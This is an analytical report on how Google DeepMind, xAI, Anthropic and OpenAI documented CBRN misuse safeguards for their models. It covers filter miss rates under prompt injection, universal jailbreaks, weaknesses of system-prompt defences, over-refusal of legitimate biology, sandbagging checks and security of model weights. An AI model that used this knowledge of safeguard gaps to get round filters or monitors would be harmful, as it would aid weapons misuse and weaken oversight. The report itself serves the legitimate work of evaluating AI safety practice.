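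Outside testers broadly agreed with Google's conclusion. In scenarios about chemical and biological weapons, they found that the model might save time for people with technical training, while people with less training got minimal help and sometimes did worse with it. A separate assessment of radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. The finding about trained users deserves more attention than Google gave it, because the new definition includes moderately resourced attackers, some of whom would presumably have technical training.

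Google also drew on a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped fund. Panoplia randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the help of language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a much more direct test than grading written plans, because it shows whether people can carry out the steps. But Google had only preliminary results, reported no numbers, and was judging a newer model than the one in the trial.

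The evidence makes it fairly plausible that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold. But it doesn't explain why experts saw substantial uplift in parts of the process in August and minimal uplift from a generally stronger model in November, and Google didn't discuss the difference. The better baseline may account for much of it, and different scenarios might account for the rest.

### Less detail about safeguards

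Google kept CBRN mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. It wrote far more about the model's capabilities than it had about Deep Think's, but less about the safeguards on most points.

| Subject | Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google tries to block | Answers that would materially assist a CBRN attack | Answers that help with an attack "in a concrete way", but not generic or textbook material |
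| Safeguards that act before the user gets an answer | Unspecified interventions, plus rate limits | Measures that "may include" query filters, fine-tuning and input filtering |
| Monitoring of past conversations | Automated flagging, then human review | No description |
| Account enforcement | Possible loss of the account after human review | No description |
| Red-teaming of the safeguards | Universal and single-question jailbreaks, no results | The same, by internal and external teams, no results |
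| Safety case | Internal, with review by the Responsibility and Safety Council | No mention |
| Security of the weights | In line with RAND level 2 | A list of types of control, without a level |

The first row shows the clearest gain. Google explained that the model may answer requests for educational, research or defensive purposes, but should not give concrete help. However, its examples all came from hacking, and this distinction is harder to make in dual-use biology. The second row is a smaller gain than it seems, because "may include" doesn't confirm that Google used any of the filters it named.

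The November report has no safety case because Google's framework requires one only for a model that reaches a critical capability level, and Google had concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below it. The report also omits monitoring and bans, which is harder to explain because Google said it was still taking precautions. Google may well have continued both, but readers can't tell from the report.

Google expanded its disclosures in other areas. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) said it provided more information than earlier cards, including on training data, distribution and intended uses. The safety report also covered checks for whether the model deliberately does badly on tests, which would undermine any argument based on limited capabilities. Automated checks found no sign of deliberate underperformance in any risk area.

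### The 2026 framework and Gemini 4 Argon

Google revised its rules again on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a lower threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level, for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". A model that reaches this level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a full safety case.

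The company also raised its recommended security for CBRN Uplift Level 1 to "Security Level 2+". The additions include background checks, teams dedicated to insider threats and exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers. Anthropic, by contrast, had relaxed its security requirements for insider threats in May 2025.

Another new provision covers the situation that Deep Think created. When a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the company may update the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets Google change the threshold after a model has reached it, and nobody outside the company would notice because the thresholds are private. Google DeepMind left its commitment to inform governments essentially unchanged.

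A researcher at GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, reviewed the changes in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed the lower threshold and stronger security but objected that Google hadn't explained how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. The reviewer also criticised the new governance section, which is a single paragraph and doesn't identify who can block a release. Both criticisms are fair, and the second applies equally to the Deep Think decision, because the public knows the council's name but not how it reached its view.

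For most of the year Google published little else of this kind. Google DeepMind's frontier safety web page directs readers to its safety reports for full test results and mitigation plans, but in July 2026 it listed only the report for Gemini 3 Pro. By then Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described in February as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks.

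The larger change came with Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. For about two weeks only selected partners could use the model, so early access was limited in a way that the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was not. Google opened it to subscribers and developers on 13 October, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to safety.

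That month Google DeepMind also issued the much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It has a section of about eight pages on misuse safeguards, separate from the tests of what the model can do. The section describes coverage evaluations for hacking and CBRN, and adversarial robustness tests for hacking and for chemical and biological harm. The robustness tests include a method for grading how serious a jailbreak is. Google had published nothing comparable for Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro. The report also assesses Argon against both the critical level and the new lower one.

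Google also became more specific about how the safeguards work. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report on Google's announcement, three layers protect the model against jailbreaks while it is in use. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it, the second looks for dangerous inputs that appear harmless, and the third follows the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that turns dangerous. In August 2025 Google had described the equivalent measures only as "interventions".

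Punto Informatico also reported that Argon blocks more CBRN prompts than earlier Gemini models. This alone is weak evidence of better protection, because a system can also block more prompts by refusing more legitimate questions from biologists.

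## xAI's documents for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 without a model card. It published a safety framework the same month, but only as a draft, and it missed the date in May that it had set itself for a final version. On 9 July it released Grok 4, again without a card. The final framework and the Grok 4 card both came on 20 August, 42 days after the launch.

In March, METR's *Common Elements* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, counted xAI among twelve companies with published safety policies. This could make xAI's record look better than it was, because the count included xAI's draft alongside policies that other companies were already applying to their models.

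### The criticism in July

Researchers at two rival companies publicly criticized xAI. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of safety reporting "reckless", according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", according to Al-Sibai in *Ring The Alarm*. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor.

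OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 without a system card that spring. But Marks's questions were good regardless of who asked them, and nobody outside xAI could answer them.

xAI did not reply when Fortune asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI was much more forthcoming about a different problem. When Grok 4 turned out to be looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, the company explained the cause, changed the model's instructions and published the details within days.

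The delay in publishing Grok 4's model card probably didn't break a specific promise, because xAI had not joined the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments set no deadline for model cards. But xAI had promised in Seoul to report publicly on what its models can do, and it reported nothing about Grok 4, its best model, for six weeks.

The August results make the delay look worse. That month, xAI disclosed that Grok 4's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and that it had deployed filters for biological and chemical weapons. It didn't say when it had switched the filters on, and its results describe the versions available in August, so Grok 4's protection in July is still unclear.

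### Five restricted steps

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* first describes how somebody would develop a biological weapon by planning an attack, designing and building the agent, testing it, and revising the design. It then names five "critical steps" towards a biological or chemical weapon for which Grok should not give detailed information or substantial help.

| Step | What xAI restricts |
|---|---|
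| Planning | Ideas or plans for making a pathogen or chemical weapon that could severely harm people, animals or crops |
| Circumvention | Ways around controls on biological supplies and on chemical or biological equipment |
| Materials | Acquiring or producing pathogens and chemicals on official control lists |
| Theory | How traits such as transmissibility and virulence work, or how to alter them |
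| Methods | Laboratory procedures for pathogens that infect animals, and high-containment work in unapproved facilities |

xAI was more specific here than the other three developers, which kept their critical steps or threat models private. A biologist can judge from xAI's list whether it omits anything or would obstruct ordinary research. The last two rows probably would obstruct it, since vaccine developers also grow and alter animal viruses. Attackers can read the list too, but its categories are broad and partly follow public control lists, so xAI probably revealed little that would help them.

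xAI said it had worked out the steps with SecureBio, RAND, the US standards institute NIST and EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists. The list covers chemistry more thinly than biology, because the theory and methods rows concern only pathogens.

xAI enforces the restrictions with AI filters that check conversations for these topics and, when triggered, return a short refusal message. As a more basic defence, xAI also trains and instructs the model to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent.

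Grok may still answer restricted requests from vetted users, such as safety auditors or large business customers, much as Anthropic and OpenAI exempt some scientists. It may also answer if the information is already easily available, "including by an internet search". This second exception could be very wide. A lot of information relevant to weapons is public but scattered, and xAI warns in the framework that models could speed up weapons development by compiling knowledge. Anthropic made a narrower exception, for single facts that anyone can look up.

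xAI's release rule requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which would still allow dozens of answers to someone who asked a thousand. An outsider who knows the result can tell whether xAI met this numerical rule, which is an advantage over Anthropic's "significant obstacles" standard. But xAI didn't say whether the queries include jailbreaks, or whether an answer that falls under one of the exceptions counts as a failure.

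xAI left itself more discretion over what happens after a failure. If it learns of an imminent threat, it "may" notify the police, close accounts or temporarily shut a system down. It monitors what people ask Grok in public on X, the social network, but a person seeking help with a weapon would presumably ask in private. xAI described no comparable monitoring of private conversations, and no bug bounty for jailbreaks.

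xAI also claimed that its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This is about as strong as Anthropic's claim for ASL-3, which Anthropic supported by describing several of its controls. xAI described almost none of its own, so outsiders have little reason to accept its claim. AI Lab Watch called it "very implausible" in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*.

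### What Grok 4 knew about biology and chemistry

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company removed the safeguards from two versions of the model, one for the API and one for the website and app, and ran public benchmarks on them.

| Benchmark | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 Web | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (practical virology) | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
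| WMDP, biology | 87% | 88% | Not given |
| WMDP, chemistry | 83% | 85% | Not given |

The virology result stands out because the gap between Grok 4's score and the human score is so large. The comparison is rough, because xAI used only text questions and the full benchmark also includes images. xAI also didn't explain why the web version scored 11 points higher than the API version, though web search might account for it. Neither issue is likely to explain the whole gap between Grok 4 and people.

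It is harder to judge from the scores how much Grok 4 would help an attacker, because diagnosing a failed experiment on paper is different from carrying out an experiment. xAI rightly noted that a high score shows greater capability but not necessarily greater risk. The other three developers had also asked people to use their models in realistic exercises. xAI reported no such exercise for biology or chemistry, and the only outside testing it mentioned was for hacking.

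xAI had good evidence of Grok 4's extensive knowledge, but very little evidence of how much a novice could do with it. Adding filters without waiting for that evidence was the cautious choice.

### Refusal rates for crime in general

xAI then tested the model with its safeguards on, using thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent. Another model judged whether Grok had refused. The table gives the share of requests that Grok answered.

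| Type of request | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 Web |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | Not applicable |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Developers using the API can write their own, but website users can't.

These rates are very low, but they cover crime in general. In the Grok 4 Fast card a month later, xAI listed twelve kinds of crime in the test, including hacking, illegal drugs and the sexual exploitation of children. Only one of the twelve was creating or planning CBRN weapons, and xAI gave no separate result for it. If each category had the same number of requests, and Grok answered 5% of those about CBRN weapons and refused all the others, the overall rate would be about 0.4%, or 0.004, which rounds to 0.00.

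Requests with clear criminal intent are also the easiest to refuse. Someone working through xAI's five steps could ask ordinary-looking technical questions without mentioning a weapon. This is partly why the filters screen for restricted topics, and a benchmark of restricted queries should show whether they work.

xAI had such a benchmark, the one behind its 1-in-20 rule, but the Grok 4 card contains no result on it. The company published the rule and the card on the same day, so the omission is hard to put down to timing. xAI may well have run the test and passed. Readers still can't tell whether Grok 4 met the only numerical condition that xAI had set for biological and chemical misuse. AI Lab Watch reported that Grok 4 answered some direct requests about chemical weapons, while allowing that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

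### Instructions and input filters

xAI attributed much of the low answer rate to the system prompt. It put its refusal policy there, along with a warning about jailbreaks, and observed that Grok reasoned about the policy before deciding whether to answer. A company can change a system prompt in minutes, which makes it useful for quick repairs. It is a weak defence to depend on, however, because many jailbreaks work by getting a model to disregard its instructions.

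xAI deserves credit for publishing the system prompts of its consumer products. Anyone can read the exact wording and follow changes to it, whereas outsiders can judge a classifier only by its results.

In its framework, xAI listed "input and output filters" among its safeguards and defined them as classifiers applied to what users write "or" what the model writes. In the card, it described only input filters, which reject requests about biological and chemical weapons. Because of the "or", the documents don't strictly contradict each other, but readers can't tell whether anything checked Grok 4's answers.

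An output filter can catch dangerous answers to questions that look harmless. In Anthropic's tests, adding an output classifier stopped most of the harmful answers that an input classifier had let through. OpenAI also checked answers before showing them to the user. If xAI didn't, Grok 4 lacked a safeguard that both companies relied on.

AI Lab Watch complained that xAI didn't explain what it meant by "filters" or how well they worked. The complaint is fair, although Google had been just as vague about the "interventions" on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI at least named the topics its filters targeted.

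### The first filter figures

xAI published its next cards more promptly but added little about the filters. It reused the general crime test in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, and in the Grok 4 Fast card of 19 September. Answer rates in both were between 0.00 and 0.01. Grok 4 Fast scored 54.5% on the virology benchmark, somewhat below Grok 4, and xAI said that its filters remained in place on all its products. It still didn't say how much they missed.

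The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published by xAI on 17 November, reported the first miss rates. xAI had trained what it called a more robust input filter, partly on attacks generated by Grok, and tested it on single-prompt requests for restricted knowledge.

| Prompts | Biology missed | Chemistry missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 3% | 0% |
| Requests with prompt injection | 20% | 12% |

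Prompt injection means adding text intended to mislead an AI system, in this case the filter. One in five restricted biology requests that used it got through.

The direct results are well within the 1-in-20 rule, but the prompt-injection results are harder to interpret because the rule applies to the whole system, and the model can still refuse a request that gets past the filter. If the filter missed 20% of biology requests, the model would have to refuse more than three-quarters of those to keep the overall rate below 5%. Grok 4.1 may have done so, since it resisted nearly all the jailbreaks in the general crime test. xAI published no result for the filter and the model together, and it didn't say whether these prompts came from the benchmark it had built with SecureBio.

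This was still an improvement, because xAI tested the filter separately from the model, reported a weak result along with a good one, and said it wanted to make the filter more robust. It didn't publish how often the filter blocked legitimate questions, so readers can't judge how much xAI hindered biologists to achieve the low miss rate.

xAI also corrected a mistake. It had written that the crime test for Grok 4 used requests in six languages, but it discovered that, because of an error in the settings, the results in earlier cards covered only the English ones. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain requests in its reasoning mode and 5% in its faster mode. xAI warned against comparing these figures with the earlier ones, because the tests differed. But the correction means that nobody knows how Grok 4 would have done in the other five languages, which was the version of the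 test that xAI had originally described.

Oddly, the rates were lower with jailbreaks, at 2% or less. This is probably because xAI counted only answers to requests that Grok would otherwise have refused.

The November card also gave a more balanced picture of the model's abilities. Grok 4.1 again beat the human baseline on virology by a wide margin, but it did worse than people at planning genetic cloning and at interpreting figures from biology papers, where it scored 34% and people scored 77%. xAI added that the published baselines probably underestimate experts who know a particular subject well.

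### A law, a new framework and a missing figure

On 30 December, xAI (2025) replaced the August document with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which it said complied with California's new law on transparency in frontier AI. The new framework kept the restricted steps, the named partners and the 1-in-20 rule. It lowered the threshold for the harms it focused on from more than 100 deaths to the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and kept the alternative of over $1 billion in damage. It also required the people responsible for each risk to audit whether xAI was following the framework.

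xAI also repeated its August plan to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but it had added none for biology or chemistry since then.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, states that the company's input filter refused "almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge, but gives no miss rate, with or without prompt injection. xAI had used the same sentence the previous November, but had included a table of the filter's results.

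xAI may not have tested the filter again, because it also reused other text from the November card without updating it. It wrote, for example, that the new model did worse than people on the cloning test, while its own table showed Grok 4.20 at 67% and people at 60%. The table also gave Grok 4's virology score as 55%, down from the 60% in the two earlier cards, without an explanation.

Other parts of the card were new. xAI had given outside evaluators an early version of the model to test its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, but it didn't name them or report their findings. xAI also ran an automated audit and found that Grok 4.20 was more vulnerable than earlier models to system prompts that encourage misuse, complying in 32% of such scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. The audit wasn't specific to weapons, but the result shows the drawback of relying on a system prompt to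 make Grok refuse harmful requests. A model that readily follows its system prompt may also follow one in which a developer encourages misuse.

### Results without a rule

The next version of the framework took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) removed the names of its partners and the 1-in-20 rule, and added no other numerical threshold. xAI still described its strategy as identifying critical steps and blocking progress through them, but it no longer listed the restricted steps. It also shortened "input and output filters" to "filters". xAI had previously been more open than its competitors about these details.

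The new document is stronger in other ways. In it, xAI commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, broadens its security goal to cover insiders and state-sponsored attackers, and drops the exception for restricted information that is easy to find online. But xAI now promises to release a model only if the risk is "acceptable", without saying publicly how much risk that allows.

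Eight days later it launched Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. By then the company was trading as SpaceXAI. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed on 14 July, a much shorter delay than for Grok 4. In xAI's internal tests, the system with all its safeguards on refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests.

The Grok 4 card had lacked this kind of result, which measures the whole system on biological and chemical requests alone. Both figures would have satisfied the 1-in-20 rule if the requests were comparable, but xAI had abandoned the rule two weeks before it published the figures. It also did not report a separate miss rate for the filter or any biology or chemistry result under jailbreaks, so readers cannot tell whether the weakness it had found in November remained.

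The card leaves some doubt about which users had all these safeguards. xAI wrote that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters for biological and chemical weapons, whereas in 2025 it had said such filters covered all its products. It also called the model's dangerous knowledge "sub-threshold", although it had published no threshold. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology benchmark, about three times the human baseline. A later version of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* clarified that xAI had run the biology capability tests without safeguards unless otherwise stated.

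xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, reports that the system refused every dangerous request in the same two tests. A perfect score is less informative than it looks when the company doesn't publish the number of requests or how hard they were. On a separate set of severe dual-use biology questions, which had no malicious intent but could help with a weapon, the model refused 90.7%, apparently without the production filters. xAI now said it added filters on "some deployment surfaces", without naming them. It also cited its framework as the source of the capability thresholds that Grok 4.6 had stayed below, but the June framework contains no such figures.

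An outside test soon showed that results depend heavily on the difficulty of the requests. LatchBio, a biology software company, gave AI agents 46 hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research, with the danger hidden in data or mislabelled files. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of them and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks. It was the only model tested to score above 50% on both, but it did not refuse about four in ten of the hazardous attempts. xAI wrote in the same post that it considers refusing legitimate biological work as serious a risk as helping someone do harm. OpenAI, by contrast, had accepted more wrongful blocking in 2025 so that its monitor would miss less.

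## Comparing the evidence that the safeguards work

Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's own tests, but only about six in ten of the disguised tasks that LatchBio set. One model's results can differ that much between two tests, so comparing four developers that each designed their own tests is risky. The table covers one model from each developer, as the developer's documents described it in mid-2025.

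| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | xAI: Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for safeguards | Could not rule out CBRN-3 | Treated as High, as a precaution | Reached the alert threshold; could not rule out CBRN Uplift Level 1 | No threshold; strong knowledge of biology and chemistry |
| Threat actor covered | People with basic technical backgrounds | Novices, and experts working with known threats | Actors with few resources | "Bad actors", not defined further |
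| Types of safeguard named | Refusal training, input and output classifiers, offline monitoring, bug bounty, rapid repair | Refusal training, two-tier monitor, account bans, bug bounty, rapid repair | Unspecified "interventions", rate limits, offline monitoring, account bans | Refusal training, system prompt, topic filters |
| Effectiveness figures | Classifiers blocked 99.7% of known jailbreaks on 25 biology questions; public jailbreaks expected on 1 day in 5–10, or less | Model 87.9% safe on the hardest prompts; monitor recall 96.0% and 83.8% | None for the CBRN safeguards | Answered 0–1% of requests about crime in general; no result for restricted biology |
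| Products covered | All platforms, with exemptions for vetted customers; biology only at first | All ChatGPT agent traffic | Deep Think, with no detail by product | "All product surfaces" |
| Who judged sufficiency | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee | Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body | The model card names nobody |
| Claimed protection of weights | Against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not insiders with access to the weights or states that target Anthropic | Lists controls but names no attacker | In line with RAND level 2 | Against "a motivated non-state actor" |

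Only Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how well their safeguards handled dangerous biology. That makes their safeguards easier to assess, but not necessarily better, since Google DeepMind's unpublished results could be the best of the four.

Anthropic's entry for products needs a qualification because other companies' platforms also offer Claude. Anthropic said its classifiers worked consistently on all of these platforms, but that offline monitoring and rapid repair had "some technical implementation differences", the details of which it kept internal.

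### Why the figures can't be ranked

The choice of test questions can greatly change a result. The classifiers that Anthropic prepared for Claude Opus 4 blocked 64.6% of the material in one public benchmark and 100% of that from an internal trial about planning an attack. If two developers had identical classifiers but one published only the lower figure and the other only the higher, the second would look much safer.

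Results also depend on how hard the attackers try. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of direct requests about restricted biology but 20% of those that used prompt injection.

The developers define failure differently. In its robustness tests, Anthropic counts an answer as harmful if it contains at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. OpenAI counts any answer its policy forbids, including detailed laboratory help with some vaccine research. xAI's crime test measures whether the model refused. An answer with a third of the unguarded model's detail could therefore pass Anthropic's test and fail the other two.

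Finally, the developers tested different parts of their systems. Anthropic's 99.7% figure is for its classifiers, which checked answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than the one Anthropic was about to release. OpenAI tested its model and its two monitors separately. xAI tested Grok 4 with a refusal policy in the system prompt.

A recall figure partly reflects how sensitive the developer chose to make the filter. OpenAI set its topical classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, and it caught 96.0%. Any developer can raise recall by making its filter more sensitive, but the filter will then block more harmless requests.

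OpenAI also published precision, the share of flagged items that are dangerous, but this is of limited use because it depends on how common dangerous items are in the test. Suppose a filter catches 84% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half the conversations in a test are dangerous, its precision is about 94%. If only one in a thousand is, as might happen in ordinary traffic, its precision falls below 2%. The rate of wrongful blocking would be more useful because it doesn't depend on that proportion.

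### OpenAI: 2.4%, if failures are independent

OpenAI's figures come closest to allowing a calculation of how often a whole system fails. The model alone gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the hardest prompts. Such an answer is blocked only if both monitors recognise it. Given their recall, together they would catch about 80% of unsafe answers (0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804) and miss about 20%. If the monitors' misses were unrelated to the model's mistakes, an unsafe answer would reach the user on about 2.4% of these prompts (0.121 × 0.196).

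The layers' failures are probably related, because OpenAI built every layer on the same content categories and a well-disguised question is likely to be harder for all of them to catch. The invented example below, whose overall failure rates nearly match OpenAI's, shows how much this could matter.

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Model gives unsafe answer | Monitors miss it | Everything fails, as a share of all prompts |
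|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well disguised | 10% | 85% | 80% | 6.8% |
| Others | 90% | 4% | 13% | 0.5% |
| All | 100% | 12.1% | 19.7% | 7.3% |

In this example, the system fails three times as often as simple multiplication suggests, although each layer performs as well on average as OpenAI reported. The published figures are consistent with any overall failure rate from 0%, if the monitors catch every unsafe answer the model gives, to 12.1%, if they miss every one.

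We don't know how often the two monitors catch the answers that the model gets wrong, and this matters far more than whether they tend to miss the same things. The pair would miss between 16% and 20% of dangerous content however much their errors overlap.

OpenAI could have measured this by running the final monitors on the model's unsafe answers to the red-teamers' prompts. It reported something similar for GPT-5, judging that the monitor would have blocked all three jailbreaks that produced useful information, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

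The 2.4% figure is also based on the assumption that the monitors would do as well on the red-teamers' prompts as they did on the material used to test them, which was chosen differently.

### xAI: one answer in twenty

xAI's release rule allowed Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. At that limit, somebody who asked 40 restricted questions would get two answers on average. The chance of getting none is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one answer is about 87%.

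This is less serious than it sounds if an attacker needs dozens of answers, as the other three developers assume, because two would not be enough. If failures are random, the chance of getting six or more answers out of 40 is about 1.4%.

But people who get a refusal usually rephrase the question. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts at each question would produce answers to about 16 of the 40 questions. The calculation also leaves out universal jailbreaks, which would barely affect a benchmark's results if it rarely used the right prompting strategy.

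The number of test queries matters too. If a system refused all 20 restricted queries in a test, its developer couldn't be 95% confident that the true answer rate was below 5%. That would take at least 59 queries, all refused. In its August framework, xAI described its benchmark of restricted queries but didn't say how many it contained.

### Anthropic: one day in five to ten

Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. That is at most about 37 to 73 days a year, or 9 to 18 days for an attacker working for three months.

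Anthropic's estimate doesn't show how those days are spread out, which matters as much as the total. An attacker with seventy-three separate days could ask prepared questions but would find it hard to return with follow-ups when an experiment went wrong. Seven windows of about ten days each would add up to nearly the same total but would be much more useful to someone who needed continuing advice.

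Anthropic counts a jailbreak as "publicly known" if a person could easily find it with an internet search. The estimate leaves out private jailbreaks and may also leave out periods when the safeguards break down. Anthropic said in a footnote that if its output classifiers stopped working and harmful answers got through, it would consider this similar to a period with a public jailbreak, but worse. It expected such failures to be rare. OpenAI reported a "system reliability" above 99.9% for each of its monitors but didn't define the term. If it means the share of time a monitor is working, each monitor could be down for almost nine hours a year.

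Anthropic's figure is a forecast, which the company could check by adding up the days between when each public jailbreak appeared and when it was fixed. Anthropic said it would probably notice if jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected, and would then consider more costly defences.

OpenAI's 2.4%, xAI's 5% and Anthropic's 10% to 20% can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards, because they are shares of prompts, queries and days respectively. None of them is a measured failure rate for a complete system. OpenAI's number is a calculation from separate tests, xAI's is a limit the company set for itself, and Anthropic's is a prediction.

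### What the companies claimed about theft of the weights

These figures would not apply to a stolen copy of a model, which would run without the developer's filters. RAND (2024) considered unrestricted abuse of a model "eminently feasible" for anyone who had its weights. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and have computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per roughly 750 words. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

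RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts and identifies 38 ways to steal weights. It proposes five security levels, each based on the attackers a developer should be able to stop, and estimates the resources behind the attacks at the lower levels. The last column below shows where the developers' claims fit best.

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Scale of the attack | Closest claims in 2025 |
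|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Google |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far fewer resources | Anthropic, except for insiders with access; xAI |
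| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Groups able to run more than 100 such operations a year | None |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Rare even for the most advanced states | None |

OpenAI isn't in the table because it didn't say which attackers its security is meant to stop. It did say it has a programme for insider risk. RAND lists such a programme for level 3, but having one doesn't show that a company meets that level.

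Only Google made a claim that used RAND's scale directly. Its claim of level 2 is modest, since that level doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2. The claim is also easy to believe, since the level mostly requires ordinary good practice applied thoroughly.

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 are different standards. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", who roughly match the outside attackers in RAND's level 3. Several of Anthropic's controls also match RAND's list for that level, including approval by a second person and decoy systems to detect intruders. Anthropic's preliminary limits on outgoing data resemble a measure that RAND lists only for level 4, although RAND wants hardware to enforce the limits.

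Excluding insiders with access leaves a substantial gap, since protecting against insiders is one of RAND's main goals for level 3. Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws, whereas RAND advises companies at level 3 to assume that an attacker may know of such flaws. The protection Anthropic claims therefore falls between levels 2 and 3, probably closer to 3 for outside attackers.

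Read literally, xAI's claim is the broadest of the four. A disgruntled employee is also a "motivated non-state actor", so the claim would cover all of level 3, including the insiders Anthropic left out. But xAI published almost nothing to support it, so ranking the companies by their claims alone would be misleading.

The differences in security may be smaller than the claims suggest. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few might have some level 4 measures. The speaker noted that the companies don't publish this information.

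### What a common reporting standard would need

Anthropic's own criteria for ASL-3 are the closest thing to a reporting standard in these documents. They cover seven subjects: threat models, layers of defence, red-teaming, rapid repair, monitoring, trusted users and other companies' platforms. In an appendix to the safeguards report, Anthropic listed its evidence under each heading, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing. It kept the details internal for threat models and other companies' platforms.

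Even if another developer used the same headings, its results wouldn't be comparable. Anthropic says in a footnote to the red-teaming criterion that it doesn't specify how many hours red-teamers should spend, what access they should have or what result counts as a pass. It says the right pass mark depends on how well the company monitors the system and how quickly it can repair it. That is a reasonable argument against a single pass mark, but developers could still report hours and access in the same way.

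A standard that allowed comparison would need to include:

- Results for the complete product, with results for each layer on the same requests. Readers could then see how often the layers fail together.
- The number of requests, who wrote them, and the skill, access and time of the people attacking the system.
- A fixed definition of a harmful answer. Anthropic's comparison with an unguarded model is a useful start, but half the detail of a very capable model's answer could be more dangerous than all the detail of a weaker one's. Experts would need to set the required details for each question independently of the model.
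- The rate at which the safeguards block legitimate work, measured at the same settings.
- A record since release of how many universal jailbreaks appeared, how long each one worked and how long any filter was out of action.
- The products, platforms and customers that the safeguards don't cover.
- The attackers that the company's security should and shouldn't stop, on a shared scale such as RAND's, with any exceptions.
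- A target set before testing. Anthropic's monitoring criterion already calls for the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk is acceptable.

Most of this would require little new research, since a developer that tests its safeguards seriously should already have much of the information. Shared test questions would be harder to arrange, because publishing realistic ones would help attackers and let developers train their filters on the test, and the public benchmarks leave out the most dangerous material. A trusted outside body would probably have to keep the questions private and test every developer's system itself.

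RAND's levels would also need some work to serve as a common scale. RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and expects security teams to adapt them. Two companies could therefore both claim level 3 with quite different protections, and readers might not know unless the companies also listed the measures they had left out.

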